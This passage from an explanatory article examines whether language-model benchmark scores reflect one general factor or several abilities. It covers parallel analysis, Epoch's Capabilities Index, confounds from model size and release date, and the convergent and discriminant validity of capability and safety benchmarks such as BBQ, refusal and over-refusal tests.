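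| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | Parallel analysis | 2 |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 narrower |

The strongest evidence for a single factor comes from Haznitrama and colleagues. In their analysis, one factor explains 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks load above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

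Ilić and Gignac also found a strong general factor, but one factor wasn't enough. They had chosen their tests to represent four human abilities, but a model with those four below a general factor produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then supported a single factor, but it fitted the correlations poorly. The fit became acceptable when they added a narrower factor for knowledge and reading and allowed three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. In that version, the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, well above the usual figure for people. They suggest this is partly because AI tests have more questions, and so less random error, and partly because their own tests covered a narrow range of abilities, with nothing on spatial ability.

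Burnell and colleagues named their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their model also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index for which analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also produced three factors with mostly the same tests on each.

Hardy and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which starts with a structure and tests how well it fits, whereas the other studies mainly derived their factors from the data. They compared six structures on the models' answers to individual questions and preferred the one with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. On held-out answers, this structure gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors predicted answers equally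 well but did worst at reproducing the correlations between questions.

This is good evidence for a general factor plus something else, but not for six further abilities. Hardy and colleagues specified one narrower factor per benchmark in advance. When they randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fit well. Every structure left some pairs of questions more closely related than it predicted. Grouping questions by benchmark therefore explains only part of what the general factor leaves unexplained.

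### Why the counts differ

The number of factors found in the same benchmark scores can change with the rule for deciding how many to keep. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied several such rules to the same eight safety benchmarks. Two rules selected three factors, one version of parallel analysis selected two, and no number of factors satisfied another rule. Scores can also have one dominant factor and still support several. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis supports up to three. Parallel analysis kept five factors in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), but Zhu reports that in a one-factor version of the same study, the single factor explains 72% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

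Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, a number that depends heavily on the rules they chose. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are many tests and few models. It would keep more than a dozen from random numbers for 60 models and 44 tests. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No test loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgement, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any test. But all eight factors reappeared with little change when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models. They describe the number as a balance between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, and don't claim that it is uniquely correct.

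The choice of tests matters just as much, because an ability can't form a factor unless several tests depend on it. Dropping four of the five mathematics tests in the example lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.2 to 0.51, so Kaiser's rule gives only one factor, even though the models are as good at mathematics as before. Burnell and colleagues could find a language-modelling factor only because HELM includes several tests of how well a model predicts ordinary text.

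The tests in *CogBattery* have much less in common than most benchmarks. They range from remembering words to betting on one's own answers, and the largest component explains only 39% of the variance. Even so, they didn't reveal a clear set of abilities. The second dimension only narrowly passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 2.22 against a cut-off of 1.82, and its loadings changed considerably when Hou and colleagues resampled the model families. When they replaced the performance scores with measures such as how much conflicting information increased a model's errors, only one dimension remained.

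Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose each test score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated part with a variance of 1. If general ability has a variance of 4 across the models, any two tests correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the models are more evenly matched, and general ability has a variance of only 1, the same tests correlate at 0.5. With ten tests, the first eigenvalue's share of the variance falls from 82% to 55%. A sample that runs from tiny models to the best available will therefore tend to show a stronger general factor than a sample of close competitors, even if the tests work identically in both.

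Krakauer's results may be an example. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the decline to specialised reasoning models, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

Sample size also affects how many factors an analysis finds. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) analysed 19 behavioural traits, not abilities, in differently trained or prompted versions of the same models. Parallel analysis supported three or four factors with 73 to 89 versions, but only one or two with 14 to 18. The smaller sets were also less varied, so sample size may not fully explain the difference.

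Near-duplicate models make a sample look larger than it is. Many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified or merged copies of a few original models, a problem that Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. If someone copied every model in a sample ten times, the correlations wouldn't change, but parallel analysis would treat the sample as ten times as large. A cut-off of 1.57 would therefore fall to about 1.18, and a factor that had fallen below the old cut-off might pass. Near-duplicates can also give one model family's strengths and weaknesses too much weight.

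The effect of removing or merging related models varies. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, but their results were similar when they kept 1,599 or 2,415. When Zhu merged the different settings of each model, the first factor's share of the common variance in a three-factor solution rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* controlled for the original model behind each entry instead of deleting entries. Using over 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard, it found three factors in a causal chain, from general problem-solving to instruction following to mathematics.

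Near-duplicate models probably matter most in the smallest sample, the 29 models studied by Burnell and colleagues. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.11 and 3.58 on the study's reasoning factor, while the next best model scored 1.04. Based on the published factor scores, these two versions account for nearly four fifths of the variance on that factor. The "reasoning" factor therefore mostly reflects how two closely related models differ from the other 27.

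### What a count says about mechanisms

A factor describes how models differ from each other, not how any one of them works. If every model in a sample can spell perfectly, spelling adds nothing to the differences between their scores, so there will be no spelling factor, even if the models have a distinct mechanism for spelling. An ability that every model lacks won't produce a factor either.

A single factor in benchmark scores doesn't imply a single mechanism. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways one dimension could dominate. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that must be improved completely separately, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Factor analysis would give much the same result in both worlds,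 just as it can't distinguish Spearman's single general ability from Thomson's theory that tests draw on overlapping samples of many smaller abilities.

Two factors also don't imply two mechanisms, because tests can correlate when they have the same answer format or scoring rule. A model that often breaks the format will do badly on every test that uses it, whatever else the model can do. Three of the four tests that define the language-modelling factor in HELM use the same measure, the number of bits a model needs to encode a piece of text, so the factor may partly reflect that measure.

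A factor count is more useful for prediction. If a few factors reproduce most of a table of scores, testers can run fewer tests on a new model and estimate the rest. Zhu tested this by hiding each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Still, it suggests that the scores contain useful information beyond a single index, even though parallel analysis kept only one factor.

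Prediction can also test a proposed list of abilities. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, based on the psychological research each test came from. They then checked whether, after accounting for a model's overall level, its scores on the other tests in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one. Using the groups reduced the prediction error by about 3%, which was not a reliable gain, and about 15% of all possible groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. These results give little reason to report a separate working-memory score from these tests, though they don't prove that models have no working memory.

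To learn about mechanisms, researchers need to change a model and see which scores change. The data from Burnell and colleagues include a comparison close to such an experiment. GPT-3's smallest version, ada, scored −0.51 on language modelling, and the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions scored −4.00. Their reasoning scores were almost identical, at −0.57 and −0.54, and comprehension barely changed. I think this is better evidence than the three-factor result that language modelling can change separately from reasoning and comprehension. But it doesn't show that the model lost an ability. Instruction training shifts a model's predictions towards requests and replies, so the model may assign lower probabilities to ordinary text while retaining most of what it had learned about such text. If a small amount of further training on ordinary text restored the score, that would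 suggest that the model had kept the ability.

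## What the general factor stands for

One factor often accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, it explained 75%. This factor may be an ability that helps with every kind of task. But larger and newer models also tend to do better on everything, so the factor might just reflect a model's size or release date.

Researchers can test whether the general factor reflects only model size. If it did, scores on different benchmarks would not correlate among models of the same size, and a model's size would predict its score on a new benchmark as well as its scores on other benchmarks do. The same test works for release date.

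The general factor could still be real even if it were strongly linked to size or date. In a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, older pupils do better on every test, so a general factor would follow age closely. The older pupils do know more, and their age is easier to observe than what they have learned.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale, even if they have never been tested on the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of all the possible pairings. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and developers stop using them. To fill in the missing scores, they used the item response curve, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The expected score then depends only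 on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. If they score 90% on the old one and 10% on the new one, the new one must be much harder, so a model that scores 50% on the new one is far more capable than a model that scores 50% on the old one.

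The units are arbitrary, since doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to that difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

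Ho and colleagues assumed a single capability, which they say is "of course not the case", to see how well the simplest approach would work. It worked quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the curve explained an average of 81% of the variance, though those scores were also used to fit it. A check against METR's time horizons is more convincing. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

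The index is only as general as its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the method uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to create a separate cyber index, which is more relevant to anyone worried about hacking. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very good in its own field.

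### What remains without the general score

Epoch AI looked for other patterns in the same data using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to most of the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline under parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

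Models that scored high on the second component were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work, but relatively bad at interpreting video and at the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their single-capability curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

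Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. For each one, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in that subject. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does mathematics as well as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general index implies. The mathematics gap had shrunk to a point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in one subject than in another, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

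Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the "contingent" world, in which developers have to improve each ability separately. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become outstanding at advanced mathematics as a by-product. A stronger test would be to see whether scores on a very unusual benchmark also follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for them.

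### Model size

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. It usually applies to one family of models, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, because some developers get much better performance than others from the same amount of computation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a version that covers many families at once.

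They condensed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families into three components. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly programming, and all three together explained about 97%. Within each family,

S = θ log C + ν

where S is the model's level on a component, C is its training compute, and θ and ν describe how efficiently the family turns compute into capability. A second equation predicts accuracy on a new task from the three components:

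logit(accuracy) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Within a family, the logarithm of compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component (R² above 0.9). But the same amount of compute produced different levels of the component in different families, so the two could be compared as predictors. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker models and used it to predict the results of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The components predicted these results much better than training compute or model size. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024, and the predictions held up on models that came out later.

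This is strong evidence that the components capture more than scale. If they were only a noisy measure of size or compute, the actual size and compute figures should have predicted at least as well.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic, language and common-sense puzzles. The largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Its R² with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.474, and Kearns argues that this factor is a proxy for model size.

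Kearns also fitted a curve relating each task's scores to model size and subtracted it. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A short calculation shows how this fits with the R² of 0.474. Suppose that every task depends on one general factor, which explains 64% of the variance in each, and that size affects scores only through this factor. If size explains 47.4% of the factor, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of size should be

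0.64 × (1 − 0.474) / (1 − 0.64 × 0.474) = 0.48

This is what Kearns found. If the factor reflected only model size, the remaining correlation would have been about zero. The results suggest that size explains roughly half of the general factor. A better measure of scale might explain more, since parameter count leaves out the amount and quality of the training data.

### Kearns's structured capabilities model

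Kearns proposed a model that includes both size and separate abilities:

f = w log n + u

x = Λf + ε

In the first line, n is the number of parameters, f is the list of a model's capabilities, w is how much each capability rises with size, and u is the part of each that size doesn't explain. The second line is the ordinary factor model, with the task scores as x. Kearns also rescaled the scores before fitting:

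x = log((b − c) / (1 − b))

Here b is the accuracy on a task and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. On this scale, improving from 98% to 99% counts for much more than improving from 60% to 61%.

The dominant factor disappeared in the new model, where the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor had been an illusion created by size. But a version that used the rescaled scores without any information about size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling must have broken up the factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, so a general ability could still show up in the correlations between them. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, though Zhu calculated that share before rotating the factors.

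Including size improved two standard measures that balance a statistical model's fit against its complexity. This shows that size is informative about the scores, but not that the general factor reflects only size.

Kearns's three large factors may also reflect how hard the tasks are. The first covers simple counting and parsing and begins to rise in small models. The second covers tasks such as sarcasm and logical deduction and appears in larger models. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them, and appears mostly in the largest models. Three separate abilities would produce this pattern, but so might a single ability tested with easy, medium and hard tasks.

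Kearns tested the structured model's predictions by hiding one task at a time and estimating each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the bottom 80% of scores on the hidden task to estimate how it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components like those of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone.

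The structured model's lead over the principal components is weak evidence that it is better. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and it would win at least that many 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task, Temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of it. As in the study by Ruan and colleagues, a model's results on other tasks predicted its score on a new one far better than its size did. This finding is more informative because the gap between either method and size alone is much larger.

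### Release date and a 15-point pass mark

Ho and colleagues didn't use release dates in their calculation, yet the capability they calculated for the leading models rose roughly in a straight line over time. Epoch AI puts the increase at 14 index points a year since September 2024. Steady progress makes benchmarks correlate even if they have little else in common. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But it warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

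Zhu tried to separate release date from the general factor, using 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release date where Kearns had used size. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to include, 96 had scores on all 12. The first of the three factors Zhu extracted accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505).

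Zhu then fitted a straight line relating each benchmark to release date, subtracted it and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, still by far the largest. Predictions of scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work also suggest that the factor reflects more than release date. Release timing and scale together explained 46% of the variance in those scores, while the average of a model's other scores explained 77%. Like age in the school example, release date stands for many real improvements, including better data and training methods, so subtracting it also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges.

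Before the analysis, Zhu decided to count the hypothesis as supported only if adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

| Models analysed | Fall in the first factor's share | Verdict at 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 14.9 points | Fail |
| 89 base models, one configuration each | 24.1 points | Pass |
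| 58 with known training compute | 16.5 points | Pass |

The verdict depended on the main unit of analysis, which Zhu changed along the way. The original plan was to use one configuration per base model, which would have produced a pass. Zhu had also set the pass mark at 15 points based on a misreading of Kearns's results. Zhu discloses all this and kept the pass mark unchanged, which is good scientific practice. But the 95% interval for the 14.9-point fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7, too wide to tell whether the true fall was above 15 points or even above zero. A better summary than "pass" or "fail" is that release date probably explains some of the first factor's dominance, but it is unclear how much.

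### How one factor and several can both be right

Zhu also asked whether the study's four "economic" benchmarks, which cover professional and agentic work, measure something that the other eight don't. GDPval compares the quality of models' work on paid professional tasks. The other three economic benchmarks test work in a computer terminal, banking procedures and the use of software tools.

In a structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. That factor was not specifically economic, because a broad knowledge test and a test of hard terminal tasks that Zhu had classed as scientific coding also loaded mainly on it.

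The predictive test, in which Zhu estimated each hidden benchmark from the other eleven, produced a different result. With ridge regression, a linear method, three factors reduced the mean squared error on the economic benchmarks by 0.037 compared with a simple average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Zhu had rescaled every benchmark to a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error fell from about 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gain was modest but nearly identical when Zhu kept only one configuration per base model.

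The gain was slightly larger on the other eight benchmarks, at 0.048, so the extra information wasn't specifically about economic work. Zhu also never hid all four economic benchmarks at once, so some of the gain on each may have come from the other three.

With the two methods based on decision trees, the three factors instead increased the error by 0.18 and 0.23. These methods probably had trouble combining the factors. A linear method can recover a model's overall level by adding its factor scores, whereas a tree splits the models by one factor at a time and has only 96 models to learn from. The larger errors are therefore weak evidence that the extra factors are useless, but they show that the gain depends on the method.

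The structural and predictive results can both be right, because parallel analysis tests whether a second factor stands out clearly from chance, while a predictive test shows whether information beyond a single index reduces errors. In the earlier example of five mathematics and five reading tests, parallel analysis would keep only one factor with about 100 models, because that sample is too small for it to detect the second ability. But separate averages for mathematics and reading would explain 76% of the variance in a mathematics test, compared with 66% for a single average of the other nine tests.

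Zhu recommends that anyone introducing a benchmark run both tests. If the benchmark passes both, it measures something new. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares with existing benchmarks some structure that a single index misses. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again. The predictive test requires related benchmarks, so for a completely new ability Zhu recommends comparing the scores with an outside measure.

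### When to report one number

A single index predicts other benchmarks well enough to track progress over several years or identify models that are far behind. A plain average may be safer than a factor score. Zhu's first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, far less than the average did, and Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the factor's direction.

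The remaining errors matter for decisions about a particular kind of work. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of 0.47 standard deviations is more than 9 points, enough to put two similar models in the wrong order. Zhu therefore recommends publishing the separate scores as well, even though the structural test showed only one factor.

The general index helps least in choosing between the best current models, because their scores are so close. When Ho and colleagues published their results, the top ten models were within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the measured rate. A buyer choosing between such models would learn more from their scores on the relevant kind of work, such as software engineering or mathematics.

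## Whether tests named after an ability measure it

Separate scores for reasoning, coding or safety help a buyer only if the tests measure what they are named after. Convergent evidence for this is that a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same attribute, and discriminant evidence is that they agree less with the results of tests of different attributes. A new reasoning test should rank models much as other reasoning tests do, and its ranking should match those of factual knowledge tests less closely.

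### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to collect both kinds of evidence at once. They treat every test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as a questionnaire. Two tests may correlate because they share a trait or a method. To find out which, researchers need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

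One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured several traits both by asking classmates for ratings and by a word-association test. These are the figures for two of the traits, with each measure's reliability in brackets:

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
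| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13 and the two measures of honesty at 0.12, while the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74. The classmates probably formed a general impression of each child and rated every trait accordingly. Someone who saw only their ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

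The word test's low reliability doesn't explain the pattern. Random error lowers correlations, and the usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy to 0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.27, and the correlation between the classmates' two ratings to 0.91.

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Second, they should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Fourth, the traits should be related to each other in the same way whichever method is used. Courtesy fails the second requirement because classmates' ratings of courtesy correlate at 0.13 with courtesy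 on the word test, while their ratings of honesty correlate with it at 0.14.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with a test of something else. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Its sense-of-humour section correlated at 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary mental ability test, but at only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other sections of the social test. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

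### Fifty-six benchmarks and their labels

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Developers often describe only vaguely what a benchmark measures, so the team first gave each one a label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They then ran the models on the benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings.

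They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust, leaving 48. On four of the eight, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. The other four required free-text answers to match a reference exactly, and their rankings of three models differed from those in HELM, the suite they came from. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, although 52 of its questions needed two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

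Leaving aside summarisation, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly, on average, than those with different labels. Desai and colleagues checked this using answers to individual questions, which they could do for 37 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one item response model that gave each AI model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. They then measured how often each version predicted a higher chance of success for a correct held-out answer than for a wrong one. Using two abilities raised this proportion by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The reasoning tests therefore differed from each other at least as much as they differed from the knowledge tests. "Reasoning" may be too broad a label, since these tests range from school mathematics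 to legal arguments and matching database records.

The test conditions may also have blurred the distinction. Models had at most five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, enough for a letter but not for written working, even on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. The result is good evidence about quick answers, but weaker evidence about models that work through a problem first.

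Many safety labels grouped benchmarks that correlated weakly with each other. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. Among tests of refusal, bias and safety detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Using two abilities instead of one improved prediction by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with tests of other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04.

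Refusal and over-refusal separated most clearly. Refusal tests measure how well a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure how well it answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Treating them as two abilities improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels.

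This shows that neither score can replace the other, but it doesn't show that there are two separate abilities. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. An item response model with one ability can't represent this unless researchers reverse one set of scores. Desai and colleagues reversed scores when comparing privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests with capability tests, but they don't report doing so for over-refusal. Some of the 0.062 may therefore arise only because the scores run in opposite directions.

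### Shared format or shared concept

Desai and colleagues also compared the influence of labels and answer formats on the correlations among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free text that must match a reference, and free text that another language model judges. In a regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as judge and those that don't, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for label.

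These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the regression can barely separate the effect of using an AI judge from the effect of testing refusal. Every benchmark in this group that uses an AI judge is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests use a judge. The exception, a multiple-choice test from SG-Bench, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. But it is a single benchmark, and picking out the safe option may be a different ability from refusing a harmful request.

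The results for bias are more convincing, because several of those benchmarks report separate scores for race and gender. As in the schoolchildren's ratings, scores for different things from the same test were much more strongly correlated than scores for the same thing from different tests. The correlations differed by 0.72 on average. Race and gender scores may agree within a benchmark because models with more racial bias also have more gender bias, but that wouldn't explain why different tests of gender bias agree so poorly.

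### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or just reasoning badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, with an average difference of 0.15 in the size of the correlation (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

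Part of this difference could arise even if BBQ were a good test of bias, because the other bias tests agree poorly with each other and no test could correlate strongly with all of them. The control that Desai and colleagues included doesn't rule this out. It was an over-refusal test called OR-Bench, which correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability group, but over-refusal tests agree with each other. However, an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues supports Desai and colleagues' reading, because it grouped BBQ with reasoning tests.

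BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result reported with the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model that scores higher than its predecessor may be less biased, or it may only be better at noticing that a question has no answer. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often.

Knowledge can affect a fairness score too. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about income inequality may therefore get a worse score. Scores on the benchmark did correlate negatively with scores on knowledge tests, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias tests.

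When Desai and colleagues split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth, the OR-Bench control, was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear. The gap in agreement between capability and safety labels was larger among the newer models (0.38) than among the older ones (0.21). Replacing the default AI judge on four benchmarks changed little.

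### What individual questions depend on

Correlations between whole benchmarks can't show that different questions in one benchmark measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, models several abilities question by question. With two abilities, the item response curve becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each ability, and d measures how easy it is. Take a question meant to test safety, with a₁ = 0.2 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning and d = 0. A model that is strong on safety but weak on reasoning (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1) has a 21% chance of getting it right. A model with the opposite profile has a 79% chance.

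Ai2 used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using any labels, BenchMIRT found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. This says little about how many abilities models have, because Ai2 had chosen six reasoning benchmarks and ten from a safety suite. The results for particular questions are more informative:

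- **BBQ** depended much more on reasoning than on safety, which supports the finding of Desai and colleagues.
- **WildJailbreak** mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. The harmful requests mainly measured safety, but the harmless ones were more closely related to reasoning.
- **HarmBench** includes requests for phishing emails, which measured safety, and requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which had much less to do with it.
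- **WMDP** tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and it counts failing to provide that knowledge as the desired result. Models with stronger reasoning therefore scored lower.

WMDP scores can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that refuses to answer, since neither gives the correct answer. In Desai and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Ai2 concludes only that one score can combine several signals, not that these benchmarks are necessarily flawed.

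*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reduced eight safety benchmarks to three factors, which explained 77% of the variance in the estimated abilities of 134 models. The first factor was refusal strictness. Two refusal tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, while a hard version of OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, fell at the opposite end of this factor, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. This supports the idea that refusal and over-refusal scores mostly reflect one tendency.

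The second factor, truthfulness, combined TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, which its developers designed to test refusal. The third, "contextual harm", combined the refusal test AdvBench with the health test Health-ORSC. Only these two of the eight tests grade answers by searching for fixed strings, so this factor may reflect the grading method rather than an ability. Not every rule for counting factors supported a third, and the study warns that its factor names are not validated.

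The study also shows a problem with averaging such scores. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard OR-Bench had an average correlation of −0.18 with each other, so part of what they measure cancels out when their scores are averaged. Reversing the OR-Bench score raised the average correlation to 0.78, but the combined score then measures strictness, and a model that refused every request would get the highest score. How to weigh refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones is a value judgement that factor analysis can't settle.

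### Disabling parts of a model

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which abilities a benchmark requires by damaging a model and seeing what it could no longer do. They chose ten abilities, such as deduction and recall of facts, and had an AI model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Ten volunteers matched 92.2% of a sample of these questions to the intended ability.

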